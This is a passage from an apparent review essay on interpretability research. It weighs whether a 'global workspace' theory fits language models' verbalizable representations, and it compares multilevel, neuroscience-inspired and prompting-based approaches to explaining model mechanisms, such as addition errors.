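Numbers present a similar problem. Swapping number words often failed, either because the model calculates with small numbers outside the workspace or because the lens doesn't capture how it represents them. Without a separate test to decide between these explanations, the theory is consistent with both successful and failed swaps.

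A less ambitious label, such as "shared scratchpad", would predict many of the same results. "Global workspace" adds claims about how information gets in. In the brain theory, contents compete for entry and one interpretation suddenly wins. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by blending the inputs for two countries. In early layers the activations followed the blend smoothly, but from a little over a third of the way through the model they switched sharply to one country or the other. This fits the theory, although a sharp switch could also occur in a network without a workspace. However, they found no separate specialised processors, and a transformer lacks the feedback loops that spread information in the brain.

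The strongest evidence that the label is useful comes from a new prediction. If a model reasons with the same representations it uses for reports, then training that changes what it would report should also change its behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and removing the new concepts from the J-space largely reversed the improvement.

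Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's own models, whose weights outsiders can't inspect. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model, which supports the tool more than the theory. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the brain theory. They say that the study was still changing as they wrote, partly because of their questions, so their commentary is closer to a review than to an independent test.

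### Dividing the work among levels

In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), Zhonghao He and co-authors recommend that researchers who study brains or artificial networks use different tools for each of Marr's levels and connect the results. This helps researchers say which question a method answers, but it doesn't settle what to do when two findings appear to compete. For example, one could assign the heuristic neurons to implementation and the helix to representation, but Nikankin and colleagues also claim that no single coherent algorithm exists.

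Martina Vilas and co-authors (2024) propose a framework for "inner interpretability", the study of mechanisms inside AI systems. They argue that critics of this field raise problems cognitive neuroscientists have already faced, and recommend borrowing the neuroscientists' strategies for building mechanistic explanations. Standard neuroscience methods produced misleading results in the microprocessor study, so that advice needs care. A general framework also can't determine in advance how closely a model must match an algorithm, or what level of detail to choose.

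In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025), Ari Holtzman and Chenhao Tan argue that prompting a language model, which requires no access to its internals, is a form of behavioural science and a necessary complement to studying its mechanisms. Prompts can reveal, for example, the errors that researchers predicted from the training objective. But several algorithms often fit the same behaviour, and response times are less informative for language models than for people. A model uses the same layers for every token, so when it answers a sum in one token, its response time is little indication of how hard the sum was.

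Errors in addition show how much prompting can reveal about a model. Kantamneni and Tegmark needed only GPT-J's answers to reject the idea that its errors come from failing to carry, but they had to examine its neurons and scores to find where the errors arise.
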